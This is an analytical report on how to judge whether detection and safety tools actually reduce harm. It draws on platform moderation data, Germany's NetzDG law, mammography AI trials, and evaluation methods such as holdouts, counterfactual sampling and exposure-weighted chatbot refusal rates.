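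Instead of prevalence, YouTube reports the violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos breaking any of its rules except those on spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, this rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.23–0.27% a year later, and was 0.08–0.09% in late 2024. Nearly three quarters of the fall came in the first year, and the rate has changed little since 2021. It does not separate hate speech from other violations, and it excludes comments, where much of the abuse on YouTube appears.

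The rate can change when the rules do, even if people watch the same things. YouTube attributes a slight increase in early 2025 to tightening its policy on online gambling.

### Meta's cut in automated enforcement

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would remove less content. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it continued to search for illegal and very serious content but relied more on user reports for the rest. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

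When Meta scaled back its classifiers, it created a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can study by comparing conditions before and after. If the classifiers had been preventing much harm, people should have seen more harmful content afterward.

| Quarter | Wrongful removals | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals (estimate for December) | 0.06–0.07% |
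| Q1 2025 | Half as many in the US as in Q4 2024 | About 0.09% |
| Q3 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Q4 2025 | About the same rate, apart from a brief fault | 0.15–0.16% |
| Q2 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Wrongful removals probably became rarer, but it is hard to tell by how much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claims that the number of mistakes in the US fell by more than 75%. That number would also fall by 75% if Meta removed a quarter as many posts at the same error rate. The error rate is more informative, but Meta's first worldwide figures for it, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), came after the change. They are close to the low end of the rough estimate for December 2024, so the error rate may have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

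Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled. Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed a fall of about a fifth at the end of the year to adjustments in its detection software. These two changes are the best signs in Meta's data that its classifiers affect what people see, since exposure rose when the company loosened enforcement and fell when it adjusted the software.

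However, Meta attributes most of the increase in the third quarter of 2025 to new training for the reviewers who label its samples. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) explains the latest rise as a result of real-world events. Even if all these explanations are correct, nobody outside the company can work out how much of the threefold increase came from the cut in enforcement.

The figures for abuse changed less. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Meta described its results as generally stable and did not list hateful conduct among the exceptions. A spokesman said the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

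But Meta changed its definition of hateful conduct when it cut enforcement. The new rules allow users to call gay people "mentally ill" and immigrants "trash", according to 404 Media's *Meta users feel less safe since it weakened hateful conduct policy*. Views of such posts no longer count towards prevalence.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of every 100,000 views are of content that breaks Meta's old hate speech rules, and that the new rules permit the content in 8 of those views. The published prevalence falls from 0.020% to 0.012%, although users see the same content. If views of all this content then increase by half, the published figure rises to 0.018%. That is still below the original figure, even though 30 views per 100,000 are now of content that would have broken the old rules. Meta could solve this problem by having the same reviewers label samples from 2024 and 2025 under one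 set of rules.

Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. This could make larger samples affordable, but if the measurement and enforcement software miss the same insults, those insults will stay up and be left out of the prevalence estimate.

### Abuse of US lawmakers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to judge nearly 8 million comments on Facebook posts by US lawmakers from the six months before and after Meta changed its speech rules. It applied Meta's current rules to all the comments, so that both periods were held to the same standard. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that comments breaking the rules on threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hateful comments from 6,900 to 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900.

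CCDH's results don't necessarily contradict Meta's. Abuse of a few hundred politicians could quadruple with almost no effect on the average across all of Facebook. CCDH also counted the number of abusive comments, so any overall growth in commenting would account for part of the increases. The second period began with a new president and a new Congress, and Meta started showing people more political content at about the same time. The researchers pointed to both this greater exposure and the looser rules, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*.

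The AI could also have flagged many of these comments by mistake. It flagged only about 1.3% of all comments, and a false positive rate of 1% would produce nearly 80,000 flags. But such errors would not explain a fourfold increase unless harmless comments had also multiplied or become angrier. To separate the effect of Meta's change from that of politics, CCDH would have needed to compare these comments with ones addressed to the same lawmakers on a platform that had not changed its enforcement.

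Meta's new approach relies more on users to report abuse, but reports cannot replace a classifier if the platform ignores most of the valid ones. There is some evidence that reporting does not work well. In early 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 Instagram accounts and posts that it considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. The League chose the items itself, and some may have been allowed under Meta's looser rules, so the true failure rate is uncertain.

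### Comments just above and below the threshold

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared Facebook comments just above and just below the threshold for deletion. They also measured how much deletion affected people's later behavior and for how long. The classifier was designed to detect violence and incitement, not hate speech, and the data covered 1.3 million adults who commented in English in the US in the summer of 2022.

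For each user, the researchers found the first comment that scored within 5 percentage points of the threshold, then counted how many of that user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. A score above the threshold did not guarantee deletion, because other systems could exempt a comment, and users could report a comment that scored below it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing one jump at the threshold by another:

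effect of deletion = change in later rule-breaking at the threshold ÷ change in the probability of deletion at the threshold

For example, if later rule-breaking fell by 0.06 comments per user at the threshold and the probability of deletion rose by 50 percentage points, a deletion would reduce later rule-breaking by 0.12 comments per user.

Among people with no recent violations, every 100 deletions prevented about 12 rule-breaking comments by the same people in the following week and 19 over four weeks, counting only comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The first-week reduction was about half the average for similar users just below the threshold, who had 23 such comments per 100 people.

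In the first week, these users also wrote about 4.6 fewer comments of any kind, compared with an average of 13. By the third week this drop was no longer statistically significant, but they still broke the rules less often. The deletions seem to have led some people to follow the rules without driving them away.

In threads with 20 or fewer comments, each deletion reduced the number of later rule-breaking comments by about 0.95, from an average of 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. Much of this reduction happened because the conversation ended sooner. Later comments fell from about 28 to 15, so the share that broke the rules fell proportionally less, from about 5.4% to 3.8%.

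The main objection to the study is that it counts only the later rule-breaking that Facebook caught. Someone whose threat is removed may learn to misspell the next one or use coded language, and the study would count this as an improvement. Having people label a random sample of later comments from both groups would show how often this happens.

The study may underestimate the effect of deletion, because Facebook usually hid the comments just below the threshold instead of leaving them fully visible. The results also may not apply to the current system, because Meta has raised some of its thresholds since 2022.

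### Germany's NetzDG law and attacks on refugees

Better behavior on Facebook may not reduce violence. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) used Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) to test for an effect on violence. From October 2017 the law required large platforms to remove hateful content within 24 hours of a user's report, and from January 2018 they risked fines of up to €50 million.

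To check whether online speech had changed, the team first used Google's Perspective software to score the toxicity of 811,332 German tweets containing the word for "refugee". After the law took effect, toxicity fell by about 19% among the quarter of users who had been most toxic before, compared with other users. Among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), it fell by about 5%. The data include only tweets that were still online, so part of the fall came from removals and part from people writing less toxic tweets.

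To measure violence, the researchers counted incidents against refugees by municipality and quarter, using records of 10,080 incidents between 2016 and 2019, most of them attacks on refugees' homes. If online hate contributed to the attacks, the law should have reduced them most where more people had been reading such hate. The researchers measured this exposure by the number of users of the AfD's Facebook page per head, and compared the change in attacks between places with many such users and places with few.

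Before the law, attacks followed similar trends in municipalities with more and fewer AfD Facebook users. Afterwards, a municipality with one standard deviation more of these users had about 1% fewer attacks than would have been expected without the law. This percentage is approximate because most places had no attacks in most quarters, so the researchers used a logarithm-like scale that allows zeros. On that scale, the estimated fall was 0.009, which is nearly 8% of the pre-law average of 0.12. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that attacks fell than of how much they fell.

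The most obvious alternative explanations are that fewer refugees were arriving in Germany and that a federal election took place in September 2017. Either event should have affected places with many AfD voters, but it would also have to explain why attacks rose in those places relative to others while falling in places with many AfD Facebook users. Refugee arrivals had also slowed more than a year before the law, and controlling for the number of refugees in each place did not alter the result.

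In a separate analysis, the team used data from 21 other countries to estimate how many violent hate crimes of all kinds Germany would have had without the law. The actual number was about 250 a year lower. The homicide rate, which the law should not have affected, showed no clear change. This evidence is weaker than the comparison within Germany. Lithuania accounted for 55% of the estimate, although leaving it out gave similar results. The p-value was 0.045, or about 1 in 22, because Germany had the most extreme change of the 22 countries. If even one other country had had a larger fall, the result would not have been statistically significant.

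The law seems to have worked by making it harder to organize attacks. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, though the team could identify the number of attackers in only 9% of cases. Surveys found no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees, even among AfD supporters.

Some hate may have changed form instead of disappearing. ISD's *New research analyses impact of far-right campaigns in Germany* describes a think tank's study of 1.6 million far-right posts from February 2017 to February 2018. Openly racist posts became less common after the law, but posts in coordinated far-right campaigns rose from about 90,000 to 300,000 a month. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the law increased the number of users on the big platforms by about 8%, which suggests that people did not abandon them. Their data do not cover the small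 sites and private chats where the most extreme users might have gone.

The law may also have suppressed legitimate speech. Germany fell from third place in 2016 to seventeenth in 2020 on an index of freedom of expression based on expert opinion, although it is unclear whether the law was responsible. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) suggest using AI to soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. They think this would distort debate less, but having platforms rewrite users' posts would raise other objections.

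### From a deleted post to fewer attacks

No study described here measures whether a classifier's deletions reduce violence, and the evidence for the steps by which they could do so varies widely in strength. The comparison around the threshold is good evidence that automatic deletion reduces later rule-breaking on the platform, at least for borderline comments. The NetzDG results are reasonable evidence that removing more hate speech can reduce violence, at least in a country where people were using social media to organize attacks.

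The German law's results may not carry over to classifiers. Users report posts that they have seen and found offensive, while a classifier with a high threshold removes the posts it scores highest, which may not be the ones that lead to attacks. The threat of fines also made the law well known, and some users may have moderated their language out of fear of prosecution, which a classifier that quietly deletes comments would not cause. The two results may still be related, because a deleted post is gone whether software or a user found it first, and platforms may have responded to the law by improving their software.

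Researchers could use Meta's weakening of enforcement in January 2025 to test whether moderation affects attacks on minorities. They could compare how attacks changed after that month in places where many people had followed hateful Facebook pages and in places where few had. They would have to separate the effect of weaker enforcement from that of the change of government in the same month, which may also have influenced how willing people were to carry out such attacks.

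## Cancer-detection software: a detector tested against health outcomes

Breast cancer screening offers better evidence about detectors than most fields, because hospitals can later find out which women had cancer. Software has marked suspicious areas on mammograms for almost thirty years. The first generation did well in laboratory tests and American clinics adopted it widely, but in everyday use it did not help radiologists find more cancers. Modern AI did better in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists using it found 29% more cancers with little more than half the reading workload, although the trial did not establish whether fewer cancers appeared between screenings.

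### Approval based on reader tests

In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, a program for computer-aided detection. A radiologist examined the mammogram first, then switched on the software and looked again at the areas it had marked. According to the FDA (1998), studies showed that the program raised the share of cancers radiologists detected from about 80% to almost 88%. The manufacturer carried out the studies that supported the approval.

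Radiologists call this share sensitivity. It is the same as a classifier's recall, but in screening, "recalling" a woman means calling her back for more tests.

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) shows why people expected so much of the software. The team collected earlier mammograms of 427 women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these mammograms should have led to more tests, and the software had correctly marked 89 of those. If radiologists had acted on all 89 marks, their sensitivity would have risen from 79% to about 95%. But nobody in this part of the study had to tell the 89 correct marks from the false ones.

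In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, increased its payments for using the software. By 2008 clinics used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The software later cost the US health system more than $400 million a year.

### Results in everyday use

MDedge describes a study by Fenton and colleagues (2007) of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three US states. Seven of the facilities introduced the software during the study. Their false positive rate then rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, and they performed a fifth more biopsies per mammogram. The number of cancers they found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

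A follow-up with 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres suggests a smaller increase in false alarms. At centres that introduced the software, the share of women called back rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, according to NEJM Clinician. Sensitivity did not change.

In 2015 researchers from a US network of screening registries compared readings with and without the software, using 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in both groups. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and the false positive rates were almost equal. The study addressed the possible objection that radiologists in earlier research had been learning to use an early product on film. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference.

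Some of these radiologists worked both with and without the software, and they found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without. The software may have made them worse at finding cancer, or clinics may have used it on more difficult cases. None of these US studies randomly assigned women to be screened with or without the software, so they are better evidence that the large promised gain did not appear than that the software did harm.

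### Why the laboratory gain disappeared

The base rate explains much of this. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, of which 31 (26%) were cancers that screening had missed. With the software, the share of cancers they detected rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women they would have called back rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. Across all readers, this meant 58 more correct detections and 118 more false callbacks, or about two false callbacks for each extra correct detection.

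In real screening, only about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. With the same changes in the two rates, screening 1,000 women would find about half an extra cancer and call back 69 more healthy women, or about 140 false callbacks for each extra cancer. Fenton's team estimated about 157 extra callbacks per extra cancer in clinics. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the laboratory test used only cancers that were hard to see, but the calculation shows how a trade-off that is reasonable in a test can be poor in practice when so few women have cancer.

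The software also put two to four marks on a typical mammogram. Even if it had helped radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, they would have had to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists who dismiss that many false marks will probably dismiss some correct ones too.

Radiologists may also have relied on the software too much. In one laboratory test, they were less likely to judge a visible tumour suspicious if the software had left it unmarked. In another, the marks had no overall influence on them, so this explanation is less certain than the one based on the base rate.

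The kind of cancer found also matters. The software was good at spotting tiny calcium deposits, often a sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Radiologists who used it found more of these cancers but not a greater number of invasive ones. Some in situ cancers would never have made the woman ill.

The FDA's current rules, which Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)* reproduces, require manufacturers to show that cancer-detection software improves radiologists' accuracy, but not that it improves patients' health.

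### The Swedish trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which tested a newer program called Transpara. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups after staff had taken their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI, as is usual in Europe.

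In the other group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring images, but radiologists were supposed to examine the images before switching on the marks.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
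|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists found 76 more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The increase in cancers found grew during the trial. Among the first 80,033 women, it was about 20% and narrowly missed statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become used to the AI and learned to trust it.

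Transpara is probably much more accurate than the software of 1998, but the trial also used it differently. The score gave radiologists an estimate of how common cancer was among images like the ones in front of them, so they could be more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of the others. Radiologists also used their own judgment. The AI placed 655 examinations in its highest risk group, and radiologists were instructed to call back all of these women except in obvious false alarms, but they called back only 39%.

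### Why interval cancers are a better measure

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a woman's screening finds nothing and before her next screening, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. Many cause symptoms, so counting them comes closer to measuring the harm that screening is meant to prevent.

The number of cancers found at screening is less informative because some of them would never have caused illness. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment they don't need. Software could raise the number of cancers found just by detecting more harmless ones, but this would not reduce interval cancers.

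Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer with AI. Lund University announced this as "Fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is true of the women in the trial, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

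The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Hospitals can therefore cut the reading by almost half without making screening much less safe. But Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority". A trial would need nearly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

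Large interval cancers and those of an aggressive type were also rarer in the AI group. The biggest difference was in aggressive types (43 cases versus 59), but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

Sensitivity did improve significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. It was calculated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if the extra cancers are harmless. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

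### The extra cancers

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed in that group afterwards. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, which leaves 65 extra diagnoses to explain. Chance probably accounts for some. Others may be cancers that the next regular screening would have found anyway, a year or two later. The rest may be overdiagnosis.

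*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, takes the optimistic view, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the standard group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next round of screening would help to settle the question, because if AI had mostly found dangerous cancers early, the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round, especially advanced ones.

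### Why interval cancers are not deaths

Many women with interval cancers recover, and some women die of cancers that screening found. If all 11 of the "missing" interval cancers were a real effect of AI, and earlier treatment saved one life for every five of them, AI would have prevented about two deaths among 53,000 women, far too few for this trial to detect. It took two to three decades of controversy to prove that mammography itself saves lives, according to an editorial quoted by MDedge.

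A larger trial is now recruiting in England (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It will invite nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). If half the women were screened with AI and interval cancers were as common as in Sweden, the trial could reliably detect a reduction of about 15% in these cancers, but it could miss a reduction of 12%.

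The Swedish trial's results may also not apply everywhere. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain (2026) that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

### From a high score to an earlier diagnosis

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 1.7, the one in the Swedish trial, gave its top score to 45% of the earlier mammograms of women who later had interval cancers. This doesn't necessarily imply a reduction much larger than 12%, because a top score only means that the software ranks an examination among the riskiest. A radiologist still has to see something worth investigating, and most women with a top score do not have cancer.

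Interval cancers often leave no visible sign on the earlier screening mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists knew they were looking for missed cancers but found no visible sign in 69% of cases. More careful reading could therefore have caught at most about a third of these cancers.

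Better software doesn't necessarily solve this. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% for version 1.7, but the share for interval cancers was practically unchanged at 44.5%. Version 2.1 therefore scores higher on a benchmark that combines the two groups, but the improvement is in cancers that radiologists were already finding.

Using a high score to prompt a new test, instead of another look at the same image, may achieve more. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial among women whose mammograms looked clear but whom AI rated as high-risk. Those who had an additional MRI scan, which can show tumours that a mammogram does not, had less than a fifth the rate of what the researchers call "early detection failure" compared with those who did not.

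### What applies to other safety tools

The Swedish researchers tested the whole routine, including the radiologists and their instructions. Other safety tools need the same kind of test. Running Transpara alone on stored images could not have shown how often radiologists would overrule it. Similarly, testing a chatbot's suicide classifier on its own cannot show what reviewers will do with its flags.

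Other fields could also count their equivalent of interval cancers. A bank, for example, could count the frauds that customers report after its voice detector has cleared a call, and compare customers who had the detector with those who did not. It would have to follow up all customers, including those the detector never flagged.

Tumours, however, do not adapt to the software, so if AI finds more cancers in one year, it should find about as many in the next unless the machines or the patients change. Fraudsters can study a deepfake detector and adjust their methods, so even an excellent trial of one might be out of date within months. A banned user can also open an account elsewhere, a problem with no equivalent in cancer detection.

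Follow-up is also easier in medicine. A biopsy usually shows whether a woman has cancer. Swedish researchers could also look up later diagnoses in a cancer registry, whereas no similar registry exists for people fooled by cloned voices.

Random assignment need not leave anyone without protection. In the Swedish trial, women in the standard group still had two radiologists read their mammograms, and only 0.2% of those invited to take part opted out. A technology company could likewise randomly assign users to a new classifier or its current one. This would work best for private conversations. On a social network, deleting one person's comment changes what others see and write, so the company might have to assign whole communities instead of individual users.

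The rarity of some harms would remain a problem. A study of more than 100,000 women was too small to show whether AI had reduced interval cancers, which are far more common than suicides.

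## How to measure whether a safety tool reduces harm

The Swedish mammography trial compared what later happened to women screened with and without AI. AI safety tests rarely compare outcomes this way. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, found that 79% rely on pass or fail rates and 81% test only for risks their designers had defined beforehand. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harms. Some companies have used better methods for years, mostly on card fraud and offensive posts.

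### From refusal rates to exposure

Yu and colleagues suggest weighting a chatbot's failures by how often people make each kind of request:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test prompts that the chatbot refuses. Prevalence here means the share of real user requests in a category, not the share of content views. The review applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries.

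| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated exposures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are about four percentage points apart, but the exposure estimates differ almost tenfold. The paper's main table wrongly ranks violence first because it swaps the two categories' refusal rates and results. The figures above follow the paper's appendix. Multiplying the inputs in the main table gives about 1,500 for violence and 9,000 for sexual content, so sexual content comes first either way.

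The result is an estimate of exposure, not harm, as the paper acknowledges. Ten thousand erotic stories may do less damage than one useful set of instructions for an attack. The formula also assumes that the chatbot should refuse the real requests, and that they are about as hard to refuse as the test prompts. If many of the sexual requests in WildChat were for ordinary fiction, the estimate includes many harmless replies.

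A second example in the paper shows how strongly such estimates depend on popularity. In test scenarios about suicide attempts by US teenagers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times greater for OpenAI's model, mainly because the team put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Such estimates can help decide where an improvement would reach the most people, but they do not measure whether anyone came to harm.

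Yu and colleagues also try to convert exposure into a dollar amount. They imagine a medium-sized platform with 3.65 million queries a year, of which 1% are jailbreak attempts. The model fails on 0.6% of those attempts, 0.2% of the failures lead to a lawsuit, and a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year (the paper rounds each factor to a power of ten and gets $10,000). The 1% covers jailbreaks of every kind, because no figure existed for those aimed at copyrighted text. The total is the company's expected legal bill, which could differ greatly from the copyright owners' losses.

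### Testing a whole encounter

Benchmarks for deepfake detectors usually present one clip at a time, but Ho and colleagues propose testing a complete encounter. In one of their examples, a caller posing as a chief executive asks an employee for an urgent transfer, and the outcome depends on whether the employee pays.

Two of their measures have to be considered together. Attack prevention is the share of attacks in which the victim does not do what the attacker wants. Benign pass-through is the share of honest encounters that go ahead without unnecessary interruption. A tool that blocked every call would score 100% on attack prevention and zero on benign pass-through.

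They also measure timing by subtracting the time of the intervention from the time when the victim could comply. A negative result means the warning came too late, even if it was correct.

Their last measure is precision at a stated base rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 calls are attacks, and a tool stops 90% of the attacks and lets 99% of the honest calls through. It stops 90 attacks and interrupts 999 honest calls, so its precision is 8.3%. Stopping every attack would raise precision only to 9.1%, while letting 99.9% of honest calls through would raise it to 47%.

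Ho and colleagues recommend including a group with no defence, which shows how many attacks would fail without the tool. When someone impersonated a Ferrari executive, for example, the person they contacted stopped the attempt by asking a question only the real executive could answer. If 70% of attacks fail without the tool and 90% fail with it, the tool raises the failure rate by 20 percentage points and stops two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

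The framework is still a proposal, with no benchmark or results. Building a benchmark would be awkward because actors would have to carry out simulated attacks on real employees. Telling employees about the test may make them more suspicious than usual, but otherwise they would be tested without their consent.

### Sampling what the tool misses and blocks

A company can estimate recall in use by checking a random sample of the items its tool did not flag. This works only if reviewers or later events can show which of those items were harmful.

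It also needs a large sample when harm is rare. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 900 harmful messages, and reviewers find one more in a random 10,000 of the million it passed. The best estimate is that the classifier missed 100, for a recall of 90%. But the same result is compatible with about 3 to 560 misses, so recall could be anywhere between 62% and almost 100%.

Blocked items are harder to check because blocking prevents the event that would have shown whether the tool was right. Manapat's 2018 conference talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, describes how the payments company Stripe deals with this. Stripe lets through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, then waits to see whether the cardholders dispute them.

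Manapat gives an example with invented numbers. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the threshold, and Stripe lets 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 5,000 represents 20 high-scoring payments, so there are about 80,000 frauds above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds score below it. Recall is 80,000 ÷ 90,000, or 89%, and precision is 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or 80%.

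Letting through obvious fraud is expensive and teaches Stripe little, so the company lets through very few of the highest-scoring payments and more of those near the threshold, where the model is least certain. It then weights each payment it let through by the inverse of the probability of letting it through. If Stripe lets through one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, that payment counts as 10,000, and Manapat found that a single such payment could make the estimates jump.

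The calculation also assumes that payments are independent, which isn't true when a thief tries the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to block or allow a customer's whole checkout session. Even then, the method measures only how well Stripe recognizes fraud, not whether a thief it blocks goes on to steal from a shop that uses another payment company.

### Randomised holdouts

In a holdout, a company gives a tool to most users, withholds it from a random group, and compares outcomes. Because the split is random, the groups should otherwise be alike.

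*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Each covered 100,000 members, half with a filter and half without. In the first, the filter hid a comment only after someone had reported it and a classifier had scored it as likely to break the rules. Views of offensive comments fell by just 12%, probably because most people had seen the comments before anyone reported them.

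The second trial began in November 2023 and used Google's Perspective software to score posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%. But members with the filter visited Nextdoor about as often as members without it, read and wrote about as much, and wrote no fewer offensive posts or comments. The only other significant change was a slight fall in the average toxicity of the comments they read.

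The finding about offensive writing is less certain than it looks, because the trial could have missed a substantial reduction. The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. That is about 7% of the average for visits, but roughly half the average number of offensive comments, because members wrote so few of them.

A holdout of individual users can also miss the effects users have on one another. If a whole neighbourhood had the filter, someone who wrote an offensive post might get no reaction and lose interest.

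Users can also respond to a safety measure by leaving the platform. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok. The app replaced the personalized feed of a random group of users with randomly chosen posts. Their exposure to toxic content fell by 27%, but their use of the app fell by 35%. Users who had been most interested in toxic content used the app less and searched for posts the feed no longer showed them, and a survey found that the most affected users switched to other apps. The app's own records would have overstated the benefit because they did not include what people saw elsewhere.

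### Staggered rollouts

When a company or government introduces a tool in some places before others, the places still waiting can serve as a comparison. The simplest calculation is:

effect = (change where the tool is on) − (change where it is still off)

Suppose a bank's fraud victims rise from 10 to 12 per 10,000 customers in regions with a new detector, and from 10 to 15 in regions without it. The detector's estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 2 − 5 = −3, or three fewer victims per 10,000 customers than expected without it, even though fraud rose in both groups of regions.

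This assumes that the two sets of regions would have followed the same trend without the detector. The assumption fails if, for example, the bank starts where fraud is growing fastest. Choosing the order of the regions at random would prevent that. Otherwise, researchers can at least check whether the regions followed similar trends beforehand, as Jiménez Durán and colleagues did for German municipalities.

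Since 2023, more than 20 US states have passed laws requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in these states with a weighted mix of states without such a law. After three months, searches for the largest site that complied were 51% lower. Searches for a large site that did not comply were 48% higher, and searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, were 24% higher.

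The two main changes do not cancel out, because the sites started from different numbers of searches. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell. But a study of the compliant site alone would have made the laws look far more effective than they were. The data also combine adults and children, so we cannot tell from them how many fewer minors saw pornography.

Researchers can make a similar comparison between people affected by a single change on one platform and people who were not. In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024) studied the Great Ban, a mass closure of Reddit forums. Of the users it affected, 15.6% left Reddit, and the toxicity of those who stayed fell by 4.1%. Reddit's data does not cover how the people who left behaved on other sites, though they may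 have been the most important users to track.

### Comparison around a threshold

The study of Facebook's comment classifier is the main example of this design in online safety. The design doesn't require anyone to deliberately withhold a safeguard, but it assumes that items just above and just below the cutoff are alike.

That assumption fails if people can control which side of the line they fall on. If fraudsters learn that a bank checks transfers above $1,000, they will send $999, and transfers just below the line will then include more fraud than those just above it. An unusually high number of transfers just under $1,000 would suggest that this is happening.

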